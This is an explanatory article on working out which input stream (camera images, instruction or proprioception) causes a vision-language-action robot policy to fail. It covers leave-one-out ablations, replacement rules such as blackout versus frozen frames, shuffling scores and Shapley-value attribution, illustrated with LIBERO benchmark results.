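# Identifying which input stream caused a robot policy to fail: vision, language or proprioception

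## What it means for an input stream to cause a failure

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's current inputs into movements. Engineers usually train one by imitation, in which people steer the robot through a task many times and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded inputs. Many recent policies take in camera images, a written instruction, and proprioception, which is the robot's measurement of its own body, such as its joint angles or the position and opening of its gripper. Each of these inputs is called a stream, or modality, and a robot with two cameras has two visual streams. When the robot fails, engineers want to know which stream was responsible, but a stream can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

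### One task, three streams

A robot at a table with a white cup, a yellow cup and a plate might be told to "put the white cup on the plate". The images show where the cups, the plate and the arm are. The instruction specifies which cup to move and where to put it. Proprioception gives the gripper's position and how far it has closed.

The policy for such a task is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a network that has already learned from large numbers of images and texts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, write it in a form that, for a single current state reading, comes to

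$$\hat{a}_{t:t+H-1} = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell, s_t)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction and $s_t$ for the proprioceptive state. Each query of the policy returns an action chunk, a short series of $H$ actions.

VLAs differ in how they combine the input streams. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, which turns each camera view into 256 vectors and the whole robot state into one. A single network processes these in sequence with the vectors for the instruction. Another VLA, π0.5, writes the state as text inside the prompt, while GR00T N1 passes it straight to the module that generates actions. In all three, the action depends on the streams jointly, so the architecture alone does not show how much each stream contributes. Having 512 image vectors from two camera views and only one state vector does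 not mean that vision matters more.

On simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT produces chunks of eight actions and executes all eight before it takes in new inputs. A rollout is one run from a starting position to success, failure or time-out.

Much of the evidence on these policies comes from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) published with 50 human demonstrations per task. Its Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the object and the goal, and a fourth suite, called Long or LIBERO-10, has ten longer tasks. A task's goal is a list of conditions such as On(cup, plate), and the simulation ends when all of them hold, so the score is pass or fail. One LIBERO-10 task, which *WorldFailBench* (2026) divides into six stages, requires the robot to put a white mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the right of the plate. A robot that places the mug and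 then drops the pudding scores zero, the same as a robot that never moves. Liu and colleagues note that manipulation draws on so many kinds of knowledge that the cause of a failure is hard to determine.

### Four questions inside one

Suppose the robot leaves the white cup where it was. "Which stream caused it?" might be asking any of four things.

A policy relies on a stream to the extent that its behaviour depends on that stream, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this for language in *Encoded but Not in Control* by holding the scene fixed and changing the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and the original one in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%. Yet the same policies do respond to other changes in language.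 When a random sentence replaced the whole instruction, π0.5's success on that suite fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. How much a policy relies on a stream therefore depends on how the stream is changed.

Whether a stream carries information about the right action depends on the task, and the policy may ignore that information. With two cups on the table, only the instruction specifies which one to move. In the swap experiment, simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the policy's internal activations recovered the target named in the instruction with high accuracy, yet the robot mostly reached for the other object. A policy can also rely on a stream that should not determine the action. If every demonstration with the white cup happened to start with the gripper on the left, a policy could learn a shortcut in which it uses proprioception of the gripper's starting position to choose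 the cup.

An input stream can be faulty or unlike the training data without causing a failure. A blurred lens is a fault, and so is a joint sensor that reads two degrees off. A new tablecloth is not a fault, though the policy may never have seen one. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm putting a cube in a bowl under several disturbances. Near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points. An extra object on the table raised it by 4 points, which is a single run at 25 runs per condition.

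Would correcting the stream have produced success? Sobolewski and colleagues make this question precise for visual disturbances. Let $r(c; s)$ be the probability of failure in scene $s$ with the set of disturbances $c$. The benefit of removing disturbance $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = r(c; s) - r(c^{\setminus k}; s)$$

where $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same set without $k$. The quantity depends on everything else that is wrong at the time. Say the room is dim and the operator, meaning the white cup, typed "yellow". The camera stream is informative, the policy relies on it, and it is degraded. Turning on the lamp would only help the robot deliver the wrong cup.

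### Necessary and sufficient causes

A fault is necessary for a failure if the run would have succeeded without it, with everything else unchanged. It is sufficient if it would have caused the failure on its own, with every other input correct. In the dim room with the mistyped instruction, the wrong word is sufficient. It is also necessary if the robot would have succeeded in the dim light with the correct instruction.

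Robots and simulators behave somewhat randomly, so in practice both notions become statements about failure rates. In simulated experiments by Sobolewski and colleagues, bad lighting alone made the OpenVLA policy fail in 85% of runs, and a shifted camera viewpoint alone in 96%, so each was close to sufficient. For runs with both problems, they estimated with a model that repairing the lighting would lower the risk of failure by 0.04, repairing the viewpoint by 0.19, and repairing both by 0.86. The measured reduction from repairing both was 0.85. An engineer who tried one repair at a time would conclude that neither problem mattered much. This kind of failure is overdetermined, and in this case both faults are in the vision stream.

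A log alone can't establish which input stream caused a failure. Failures may cluster in dark images, but if the evening shift also uses heavier cups, the shift accounts for both the darkness and the failures, and a new lamp will change little. Finding the cause requires an intervention, such as rerunning the policy from the same starting state with only the light changed. Sobolewski and colleagues point out that such paired runs take a lot of computation in simulation and are hard to reproduce on a physical robot, where repeated failures can also damage the hardware.

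One successful rerun is weak evidence of what caused a failure. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took a policy that sometimes failed to put a mug in a microwave, and turned a person's one-sentence correction into a brief nudge to the robot's actions. Over 50 replayed episodes, the nudge fixed 5 of 9 failures but caused 8 of 41 successes to fail. Rerunning only the failures would have shown the five fixes and missed the net loss of three successes. The five fixes also don't show which stream was at fault, because the nudge changed the robot's actions and none of its inputs.

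### Why the loop matters

A robot's actions affect its later inputs. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) write the next state of the environment as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \epsilon_t)$, a function of the current state, the action and some noise. The next image and the next joint reading both come from $x_{t+1}$. A closed-loop test lets the policy's actions affect its later inputs in this way. An open-loop test feeds the policy fixed, recorded inputs and compares only the actions it outputs.

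In the cup task, suppose one blurred frame makes the policy move the gripper three centimetres too far and knock the cup over. From then on, the camera sends sharp images of a toppled cup, and proprioception correctly reports a gripper position that appears in no demonstration. Both streams now look unlike the training data, though neither is faulty. Anyone who inspects the inputs when the run times out will suspect both streams and won't see the blurred frame that started the failure.

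*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the general problem, in which a learner that makes a mistake may then meet observations unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, and the errors compound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds this effect. If the policy guesses a deterministic expert's action wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of an episode of length $H$, the loss in total reward is at most of the order of $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$. Over 200 steps with one error per thousand, $\epsilon H$ is 0.2, while $\epsilon H^2$ is 40. This is a worst-case bound, and many errors don't reduce the reward.

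According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), people often justify long action chunks by arguing that fewer queries give errors fewer chances to compound. But a bad frame at a query commits the robot to a whole chunk of actions based on it.

The loop also gives the robot chances to recover. Kim and colleagues watched the policy π0 miss a green pepper and try the grasp again, whereas RDT-1B missed a bowl and kept pouring ingredients into the empty space. They took the pouring as a sign that RDT-1B relied too much on proprioception over vision, which is plausible, but the video alone cannot establish it.

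Kim and Park compared two ways of ranking the input streams of OpenVLA-OFT in each phase of a rollout. One ranked streams by how much replacing them changed the immediate action, and the other by how much it changed final success in closed-loop reruns. They then replaced the top-ranked inputs and scored the resulting loss of success. The closed-loop ranking scored 0.810, the immediate-action ranking 0.670 and a random ranking 0.278. The immediate-action ranking therefore found much of what mattered, but less than the closed-loop ranking did. All 30 tasks were simulated. Because the method starts from a successful run, it is better evidence about what success needs than about why a particular run failed.

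### When two streams say the same thing

Different streams can carry the same information. If the table holds one cup and one plate, and every demonstration in that scene put the cup on the plate, a policy can infer the instruction from the image. Likewise, a camera that sees the arm shows roughly where the gripper is, which proprioception also reports. Information is redundant when either of two streams could supply it alone. In *MAEA*, an early attempt to measure each modality's share in policies for household tasks, Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) warned that the inputs may be highly complementary as well as redundant.

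LIBERO's suites differ a good deal in how much the scene leaves open about the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) shows from the task files that ten tasks share one scene in Goal, while eight of the nine scenes in Long host exactly one task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) lists the Goal tasks. The same bowl may have to go on the stove, on the cabinet or on the plate, and only the instruction specifies which. The table shows these facts alongside the success rates that Jiang and colleagues measured with the original instruction and with a random sentence.

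| Suite | What the instruction has to settle | π0.5, original → random | GR00T N1.7, original → random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | which of two identical bowls | 98.8% → 66.4% | 97.7% → 53.2% |
| Object | which object, though each scene has only one task | 98.2% → 64.9% | 98.5% → 52.8% |
| Goal | the entire goal | 98.0% → 11.7% | 97.5% → 4.0% |
| Long | little, since most scenes have one task | 92.4% → 78.6% | 94.4% → 59.6% |

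Success collapses on Goal and falls least on Long, as expected if the instruction is redundant when the scene reveals the task. The Object row fits this explanation less well, because both policies lose a third or more of their success even though its scenes also reveal the task. The nonsense sentence probably does some harm just by being unlike anything in training, which is why the choice of replacement input matters so much.

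The evidence for proprioception is thinner. Zhao and colleagues trained otherwise matched policies with and without the robot's current state, all with three camera views. Across 45 kitchen tasks, the policy without state succeeded in 54.6% of runs. Five ways of adding state raised success by between 1.1 and 3.1 points, and only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from zero. The cameras may already have supplied most of the information in the state. A policy trained with proprioception could still fail without it, because it may have come to depend on a reading that a policy trained without it never needed.

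### What hangs on the answer

The possible remedies differ widely. A dark or blurred camera image needs a lamp or a new lens. An accurate but unfamiliar view needs more training data from that view. If the policy ignores the instruction because every training scene had one task, it needs scenes in which the same objects go to different places, or a change to the network. More single-task demonstrations would only reinforce the problem. Kim and colleagues changed the network on a two-armed robot by adding a component that mixes the instruction into the visual features. Without it, the robot approached the object named in the instruction 33% of the time, which is chance level for their tasks.

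Kwon and colleagues show that a remedy can easily fail to address what went wrong. One annotator sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 unfamiliar LIBERO tasks into four modes. About half of the failing instructions involved a misread spatial reference, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl". In just under a quarter, the policy chose the right object but moved by the wrong amount, and the one-sentence correction could address only these failures. On a real arm whose base the team had moved, the correction raised success at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30. Shirt folding and box stacking, where the policy never got past the first step, stayed at 0 of 30.

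These modes describe what the robot did, not which input stream caused the failure. In this scheme, "perception failure" means that the robot took the wrong object after an instruction that directly named the right one. A poor image could cause that, but so could a policy that had stopped using the instruction, and the two problems need quite different repairs.

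## Removing or replacing one stream

The most direct way to find out whether a policy relies on a stream is to take the stream away and count how often the robot still succeeds. Write $V(\mathcal{M})$ for the success rate with the full set of streams $\mathcal{M}$, and $V_\rho(\mathcal{M} \setminus m)$ for the success rate when a replacement rule $\rho$ supplies something else in place of stream $m$. The leave-one-out score of the stream is

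$$L_\rho(m) = V(\mathcal{M}) - V_\rho(\mathcal{M} \setminus m)$$

If a robot succeeds in 95% of normal runs and in 20% of runs where a black image replaces the wrist camera's view, the wrist camera scores 75 points, which is the drop in success rate. A score near zero means that success did not depend on the stream, and a negative score means that the robot did better without it.

The formula has to include the replacement rule because a network built for a fixed set of inputs usually needs something in place of a missing one, and its actions depend on what that is. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) removed π0.5's outside camera view of the table in LIBERO-Spatial. When they replaced the image with a black one, 34 of 150 episodes succeeded. When they instead replaced the network's internal representation of the image with an average over ordinary training images, 97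 of 150 succeeded. The policy succeeds about 95% of the time with a working camera, so the camera's score is about 73 percentage points under the first rule and about 31 under the second.

### What to feed the policy instead

| Replacement | Question it answers | What the policy has never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Black image or zeros | What happens if the sensor goes dead? | The input itself |
| Average image or representation | How much depends on what this input shows beyond the typical case? | Usually the input, since an average of many scenes may resemble none of them |
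| Blur | How much depends on fine detail? | The input, if the blur is strong |
| Random noise | What happens if the sensor delivers only garbage? | The input itself |
| Frozen frame | What happens if the sensor stops updating? | The growing mismatch with the other streams |
| Stream from another episode | Does the input have to belong to this episode? | The combination of streams |
| Empty instruction | Can the policy infer the task from the other streams? | The empty prompt |
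| Retraining without the stream | Can a policy learn the task without it? | Nothing, but it is a different policy |

Success can fall after a replacement because the policy has lost information it needed, or because the replacement is so unlike the training data that the policy responds erratically. A leave-one-out score adds the two effects together. The random sentences that Jiang and colleagues fed to π0.5 probably had both effects.

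Zeros are often not a neutral replacement for a stream. If the software standardises joint readings by subtracting their training average, a row of zeros represents the average pose. If it doesn't, the zeros represent an arm at the origin of its coordinates. Either way, the policy receives a definite and probably false position. In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) describe a related problem with classifiers of text, images and sound. When every stream is set to zeros, a classifier always returns the same answer, which depends on accidents of training such as its initial weights. For the case where all streams are absent, they therefore used the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, though they thought the choice of baseline still needed more work.

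Replacing a camera image with an average can work worse than leaving it black. The network turns each image into a sequence of vectors, and Suh and colleagues replaced each vector with the average at that position across clean training images (2,550 for π0.5). Of all constant replacements, this one has the smallest mean squared distance to the real representations, which suggests that it should disturb the policy least. It did help when the scene camera was missing at the start of an episode. But when the wrist camera went black around the grasp, 115 of 150 episodes succeeded with the black image and only 76 with the average. The policy may treat the average as a real view and act on it, an explanation the team offers for a related result. Kim and Park also compare replacement rules in *IMPACT-VLA*, as part of a Shapley calculation.

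Frozen frames and streams from other episodes avoid strange-looking input because a camera really took each image. But the images don't match the current scene, and a robot that sees a cup where there is none can do worse than one that sees nothing.

Retraining a policy without one stream avoids giving it unfamiliar inputs, but only shows whether the task requires that stream. When Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 without proprioception, it succeeded in 94.4% of runs with clean inputs, compared with 93.1% for the version trained with it. The tasks evidently don't require proprioception, but a policy trained with it may still depend on it.

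### Shuffling a stream between examples

The idea of measuring reliance on a whole modality by shuffling it comes from Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, who worked on classifiers that answer questions about images and videos. They wanted a way to remove a modality that had no settings to tune. Their method keeps every other part of a test example and takes the chosen modality from another example drawn at random:

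$$P(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[f(x)=y\big] - \mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{\setminus m},\, x_j^{m})=y\big]\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct answer to example $x$, and $x_j^m$ is modality $m$ of the randomly drawn example $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Without $Z$, this is a leave-one-out score that uses shuffling as the replacement rule.

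The divisor $Z$ makes scores comparable, and Gat and colleagues propose two versions. The first is 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which adjusts for tasks that are easy to guess. The second is the classifier's own accuracy, so that a classifier doesn't score higher just for being more accurate. The classifier LXMERT answered 69.0% of questions correctly on a standard set and 36.5% when given the wrong image, a loss of 32.5 points. Always giving the most common answer scores 31.4%, so the first version gives 32.5/68.6 and the second gives 32.5/69.0, both about 47%.

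The measure exposed some shortcuts. A classifier called CSS led its competitors on a set of questions designed to penalize guessing. On yes/no questions it scored 83.1% with the right image and 82.5% with a random one, so it was hardly using the image. In another test, on videos of social situations, shuffling the video lowered a classifier's score of 67% by only 3 points. Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier on the candidate answers alone, and it reached 68.7%. Retraining and shuffling agree here, which is much stronger evidence than either result alone that the video was unnecessary and that the original classifier barely used it.

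Hu and colleagues object that a random swap mixes replacements from examples with the same correct answer and replacements from examples with a different one. In their derivation, the two cases move the score in opposite directions and cancel, so they propose reporting each case separately. For a classifier that judges the sentiment of tweets from text and picture, shuffling the text gave an overall score of 65.0. The score was −0.04 when the new text came from a tweet with the same sentiment and 97.3 when it came from one with a different sentiment.

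Random swapping averages these figures more than it cancels them. With three about equally common sentiments, a third of random swaps keep the right answer, so the average is about two-thirds of 97.3, or 65. The complaint is still valid, because the separate scores show how the classifier uses the text. For a happy tweet, any happy text will do, whatever the picture. When the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the second sentence with one from an example with the same answer still gave a score of 47.5 in one design and 7.1 in another. The first design compared the sentences, while the second relied mostly on one of them.

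A robot policy has no class label, but the correct next action can serve as one. Suppose the gripper is just above a cup, and the tester replaces the wrist image with one from another episode in which the gripper is also just above a cup. The correct action is nearly the same for both images, so a policy that relies entirely on the wrist image may still succeed. If the replacement comes from an episode in which the gripper is already carrying the cup, the correct action is different, and the policy may open its fingers or drive into the table. A single shuffling score for the wrist camera would depend on how often each case occurred. It would also depend on whether the tester borrowed one image or a whole sequence, since a borrowed sequence shows movements that this robot isn't making.

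### A black camera and a frozen camera

Suh and colleagues compared two replacement rules in closed loop on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained each policy once with proprioception and once without. Every version received images from a scene camera and a wrist camera. In each test, one camera either went black or froze on the image from the moment of the fault, while the other inputs stayed correct and the simulation continued. They ran 10 tasks from 15 starting states each, for 150 episodes per suite and condition. The table pools the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, for 450 episodes per cell, with faults that began at the start of the episode.

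| Policy | Clean | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Freezing does more damage than blackout wherever there is room for a difference. Success rates are similarly poor with a black or a frozen wrist camera, but the robot behaves more dangerously with the frozen one. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 with a black wrist camera touched objects it should not have touched in 1.4% of time steps and displaced one of them in 5.3% of episodes. With a frozen wrist camera, these figures rose to 19.5% and 42.7%. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps in none of the blackout episodes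 and 36% of the frozen ones. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with the black image and 82.0% with the frozen one.

The faults also develop differently over time. A frozen image is accurate at first, and for the first 20 steps the policies moved in almost exactly the direction they would have taken with a working wrist camera. By steps 50 to 79, the directions were essentially unrelated. Comparing a single action on recorded inputs would therefore not reveal the harm a frozen image does.

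The order reverses for dropped objects, at least for the wrist camera. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, policies without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7% (π0.5) and 42.7% (GR00T) of blackout episodes, and in 6.7% of frozen ones for both. With proprioception, the gap shrank to 4.0% versus 2.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% versus 4.0% for GR00T. These smaller gaps amount to three or four episodes in 150, and their confidence intervals touch or include zero.

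The timing of the fault changes which camera seems to matter. These are the Spatial results for policies with proprioception when the fault starts after the gripper closes:

| Policy | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66.0% | 77.3% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| GR00T | 72.7% | 58.0% | 9.3% | 26.0% |

Freezing the wrist camera from the start of an episode causes π0.5 to fail. After the grasp, the policy can mostly do without fresh wrist images, but freezing the scene camera still causes nearly every run to fail. For GR00T, the camera that looks more important after the grasp depends on the replacement method: the wrist camera when images are blacked out, and the scene camera when they are frozen, on the same tasks. A ranking of cameras is therefore of little use unless it states how the images were replaced and when the fault began.

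### When proprioception can fill in

Proprioception helped most when an image was missing. On Spatial, with a black wrist image, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of runs with proprioception and in none without it, while GR00T succeeded in 8.0% and none. Without proprioception, a black wrist image often made the gripper close at the start of the run, before it reached anything. With a frozen wrist image, both policies almost always failed, with or without proprioception. Unlike a black image, a frozen one contradicts the joint sensors, because it shows a gripper that hasn't moved.

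Suh and colleagues conclude that proprioception compensates for missing images but does little for outdated ones. The conclusion is fair for faults that begin at the start of an episode, although success rates near zero leave little room for any difference to appear. Their results for later faults are less clear. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 69.3% of runs with proprioception and 42.7% without it, and GR00T succeeded in 26.0% and 9.3%. Proprioception seems to help with an outdated image if the image still roughly matches what remains to be done.

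Tests on a WidowX arm, a small physical robot, gave similar results. The team trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting a block in a bowl and ran ten trials per condition, with faults present from the start. With proprioception, the robot succeeded in all ten clean trials, nine of ten with a black scene camera and five of ten with a frozen one. Without proprioception, it failed all ten trials under each scene-camera fault. It also failed every trial with a wrist-camera fault. With only ten trials per condition, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. The frozen camera also pushed the real arm towards its joint limits less consistently than it had in simulation. In two of the nine successful runs with a black scene camera, the robot touched something other than the block.

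Suh and colleagues tested what visual information proprioception was replacing by stopping the simulator from drawing the arm or an object in one camera's view. Whatever was hidden still had weight and could still collide. The table gives success on Spatial after each removal. With nothing hidden, success was above 93% throughout.

| Hidden from one camera | π0.5 with / without proprioception | GR00T with / without proprioception |
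|---|---|---|
| Scene view: arm and palm | 63.3% / 18.7% | 74.0% / 44.0% |
| Scene view: objects | 42.0% / 36.0% | 82.7% / 57.3% |
| Wrist view: fingers | 59.3% / 25.3% | 88.0% / 12.7% |
| Wrist view: objects | 2.7% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Joint sensors measure where the robot is, so they can substitute for a picture of the robot. They don't measure where the bowl is, and when the wrist camera couldn't see objects, proprioception prevented no failures, even though the scene camera still showed the objects. For GR00T, proprioception did help considerably when the objects vanished from the scene view, perhaps because the wrist camera could still see them if the arm got close enough.

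Blacking out the whole wrist-camera image left π0.5 at 21.3%. Hiding only the objects was worse, even though it removes strictly less information. A clear picture of an empty table falsely indicates that there is nothing to pick up, so this is another case in which false content does more harm than none. Selective removal therefore still has the unfamiliar-input problem, however natural the pictures look.

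### The suite decides which stream looks important

A policy's reliance on a stream can be detected only in tasks where the stream matters. Ablations in *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show the extent of this effect. The paper is mainly about a fast way to generate actions, which they tested on a small policy with about 109 million active parameters, running 500 episodes per suite.

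| Suite | All streams | No image | No wrist camera | No instruction | No state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4% | 82.2% | 92.2% | 82.0% | 33.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 18.2% |
| Goal | 96.8% | 85.4% | 88.0% | 8.8% | 44.0% |
| Long | 85.2% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 2.0% |

The instruction has a leave-one-out score of 2.4 points on Object, where it could seem unimportant, and 88.0 points on Goal. Without the instruction, the policy succeeded about 10% of the time on Goal, as would a robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly. The policy may be equally good at reading instructions in both suites, but only Goal requires it to read them.

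Images matter most on the Long suite, where the robot has to complete several stages and small errors have more time to accumulate. Chen and colleagues note that the Object suite keeps its layout fixed and changes only the target, so a policy can do much of the task using memorized object positions. Averaging over the four suites would give each stream a middling score that doesn't reflect its importance on any one suite.

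The paper doesn't explicitly state whether each stream was removed during training or only at test time. It describes a "no-state policy" that follows recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full one, which suggests separate training. That would help explain the contrast with Jiang and colleagues' result. A policy trained without instructions loses 2.4 points on Object, while π0.5 lost about 33 when it received nonsense instead of the kind of instruction it was trained on. The policies differ in other ways, so this comparison only hints at how much unfamiliar input hurts performance.

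The Long tasks can be done without proprioception, so the 2.0% score without state reflects how one small policy was able to learn. Suh and colleagues point out that the released version of π0.5 for LIBERO doesn't use proprioception at all, and Chen and colleagues themselves measured the official π0.5 at 94.2% to 95.6% on Long. The versions that Suh's team trained without state also did well on the other three suites.

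To investigate this failure, Chen and colleagues saved the exact simulator state from failed no-state runs on Object, just before the grasp, and let each policy continue from there. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of continuations, so the situations were still recoverable, but the no-state policy succeeded in only 5.6%. Even from points on the full policy's successful runs, the no-state policy completed only 38.9%. On recorded demonstrations, its errors had been about the same size as the full policy's, so an open-loop test would have scored the state stream near zero. They tentatively suggest that the state adds little information that the cameras lack, but presents information in a form that is easier to learn from and remains reliable once the robot leaves the demonstrated path.

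### Training with missing streams

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train the policy on some examples with a stream missing. The fall in success when that stream is removed at test time should then reflect the lost information more than the unfamiliarity of the input.

Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples. On Spatial, success with a black scene camera rose from 22.0% to an average of 94.0% over two training runs, while success with clean images barely changed, from 93.3% to 94.7%. The scene camera's leave-one-out score therefore fell from 71.3 points to 0.7. The tasks and the architecture were the same, so most of the original 71 points can't have measured information that the tasks require.

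The old score of 71 still holds for the original policy, which fails when its scene camera goes black, and an engineer who has that policy on a robot needs that score. The new score describes a second policy, which has learned to get the same information from the wrist camera and the joint sensors. Moving only the trained vision-language backbone into the original policy raised its blackout success from 22.7% to 90.0%, so most of the change was in how the network processed its inputs. Success with a frozen scene camera also rose, from 2.7% to 53.0%, but average success with a black wrist camera fell from 20.7% to 14.3%.

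Masked training can also change what a policy does when nothing is missing. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking*, trained a policy for a two-armed robot with a main camera and one camera on each wrist. At each training step, their method may hide both wrist views together or the whole instruction, but it never hides the main view. It also hides a random subset of the action queries, which are learned vectors that the network turns into movements. The method blocks the network's attention to the hidden parts, so the policy doesn't have to interpret a substitute such as a black image.

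The masking method raised average success with every stream present from 41.0% to 62.7% on ten simulated tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. On the task of handing a block from one arm to the other, success rose from 27% to 74%. When the scenes had new backgrounds, lighting and clutter, it rose 11.4 points from 3.7%. These are single-run results, and because the method hides action queries as well as streams, stream masking doesn't account for all of the gain. Still, a policy whose success with complete inputs has changed by about half is a different policy, so ablating it can't explain why the original failed.

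The choice of which views to hide in training also matters. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, hiding the main view gave 37.0%, against 64.0% for hiding the wrist views. They suggest that the wrist views often don't show where the object has to go. Their policy was also never trained on inputs missing only the left wrist view, because the two wrist views were always hidden together, so removing that view alone in a test would bring back the unfamiliar-input problem. Covering every combination gets harder as streams are added. A policy with three cameras, an instruction and a state reading can be missing one or more streams in 31 ways.

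## Sharing credit among streams with Shapley values

Leave-one-out scores use only the five of those 31 combinations that remove a single stream, but the other 26 can matter too. If either of two cameras is enough for a task, removing one doesn't lower the success rate, so both score zero, even though removing both would make the robot fail. If a task requires both the camera and the instruction, each scores the full success rate, so the same success counts twice.

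The Shapley value takes every combination of streams into account. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are input streams, a coalition is any set of streams that keep their real content, and its worth is the robot's success rate.

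### The formula and a worked example

Let $V_\rho(S)$ be the success rate when the streams in $S$ are real and the replacement rule $\rho$ supplies all the others. Starting with every stream replaced, restore the streams one at a time and record how much each one changes the success rate when it arrives. A stream's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M} \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[V_\rho(S \cup \{m\}) - V_\rho(S)\big]$$

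$M$ is the number of streams. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the streams in $S$ arrive before $m$.

Take the robot that has to put the white cup on the plate, with one camera, an instruction and a state reading. These success rates are invented:

| Streams with real content | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Camera | 42% |
| Instruction | 0% |
| State | 6% |
| Camera and instruction | 84% |
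| Camera and state | 48% |
| Instruction and state | 12% |
| All three | 90% |

With the camera alone, the robot picks a cup without knowing which one the operator wants. With the state alone, it occasionally succeeds by reaching for the place where the white cup usually stands. Three streams can arrive in six orders, and each order distributes the 90 points differently:

| Order of arrival | Camera | Instruction | State |
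|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, instruction, state | 42 | 42 | 6 |
| Camera, state, instruction | 42 | 42 | 6 |
| Instruction, camera, state | 84 | 0 | 6 |
| Instruction, state, camera | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| State, camera, instruction | 42 | 42 | 6 |
| State, instruction, camera | 78 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 61 | 22 | 7 |

The formula gives the same result with fewer terms. For the camera it is

$$\tfrac{2}{6}(42-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(84-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(48-6) + \tfrac{2}{6}(90-12) = 61$$

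The leave-one-out scores are 78 for the camera, 42 for the instruction and 6 for the state. They add up to 126, more than the robot's 90% success rate, because most successes require both the camera and the instruction and are counted in both scores. Shapley values divide those successes between the two streams.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts Shapley's proof that his division is the only one with these four properties. The shares add up to $V_\rho(\mathcal{M}) - V_\rho(\emptyset)$. Two streams that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares, and a stream that never makes a difference gets zero. When games are added together, each stream's shares add up too, so a stream's average share over ten tasks equals its share of the average success rate.

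The streams share only the difference between the result with all real inputs and $V_\rho(\emptyset)$, the result with none. Hu and colleagues divided up classification accuracy in this way for models that judge sentiment from speech and its transcript. One model was right 80.2% of the time, but always answering "positive" was right 71.0% of the time, so the streams had only about nine points to share. Divided by the model's accuracy, the shares were 11.46% for the text and −0.01% for the audio. A robot usually fails when every input is replaced, so its streams share most of its normal success rate.

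The four properties make the division unique, but they don't make the success rates in the table more meaningful. Each success rate depends on the replacement rule, and the calculation also needs runs with two or three streams replaced, which resemble the training data even less than runs with one stream replaced.

### Dividing outputs or dividing success

The value to be divided doesn't have to be success. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, divided up the outputs of vision-language models, such as the probability that a caption matches an image. Their players were tokens, the small pieces of text and image that a model takes in. They masked random sets of tokens, estimated a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each token, and added the absolute values within each modality to get $\Phi_T$ for text and $\Phi_I$ for images. The share of text is

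$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

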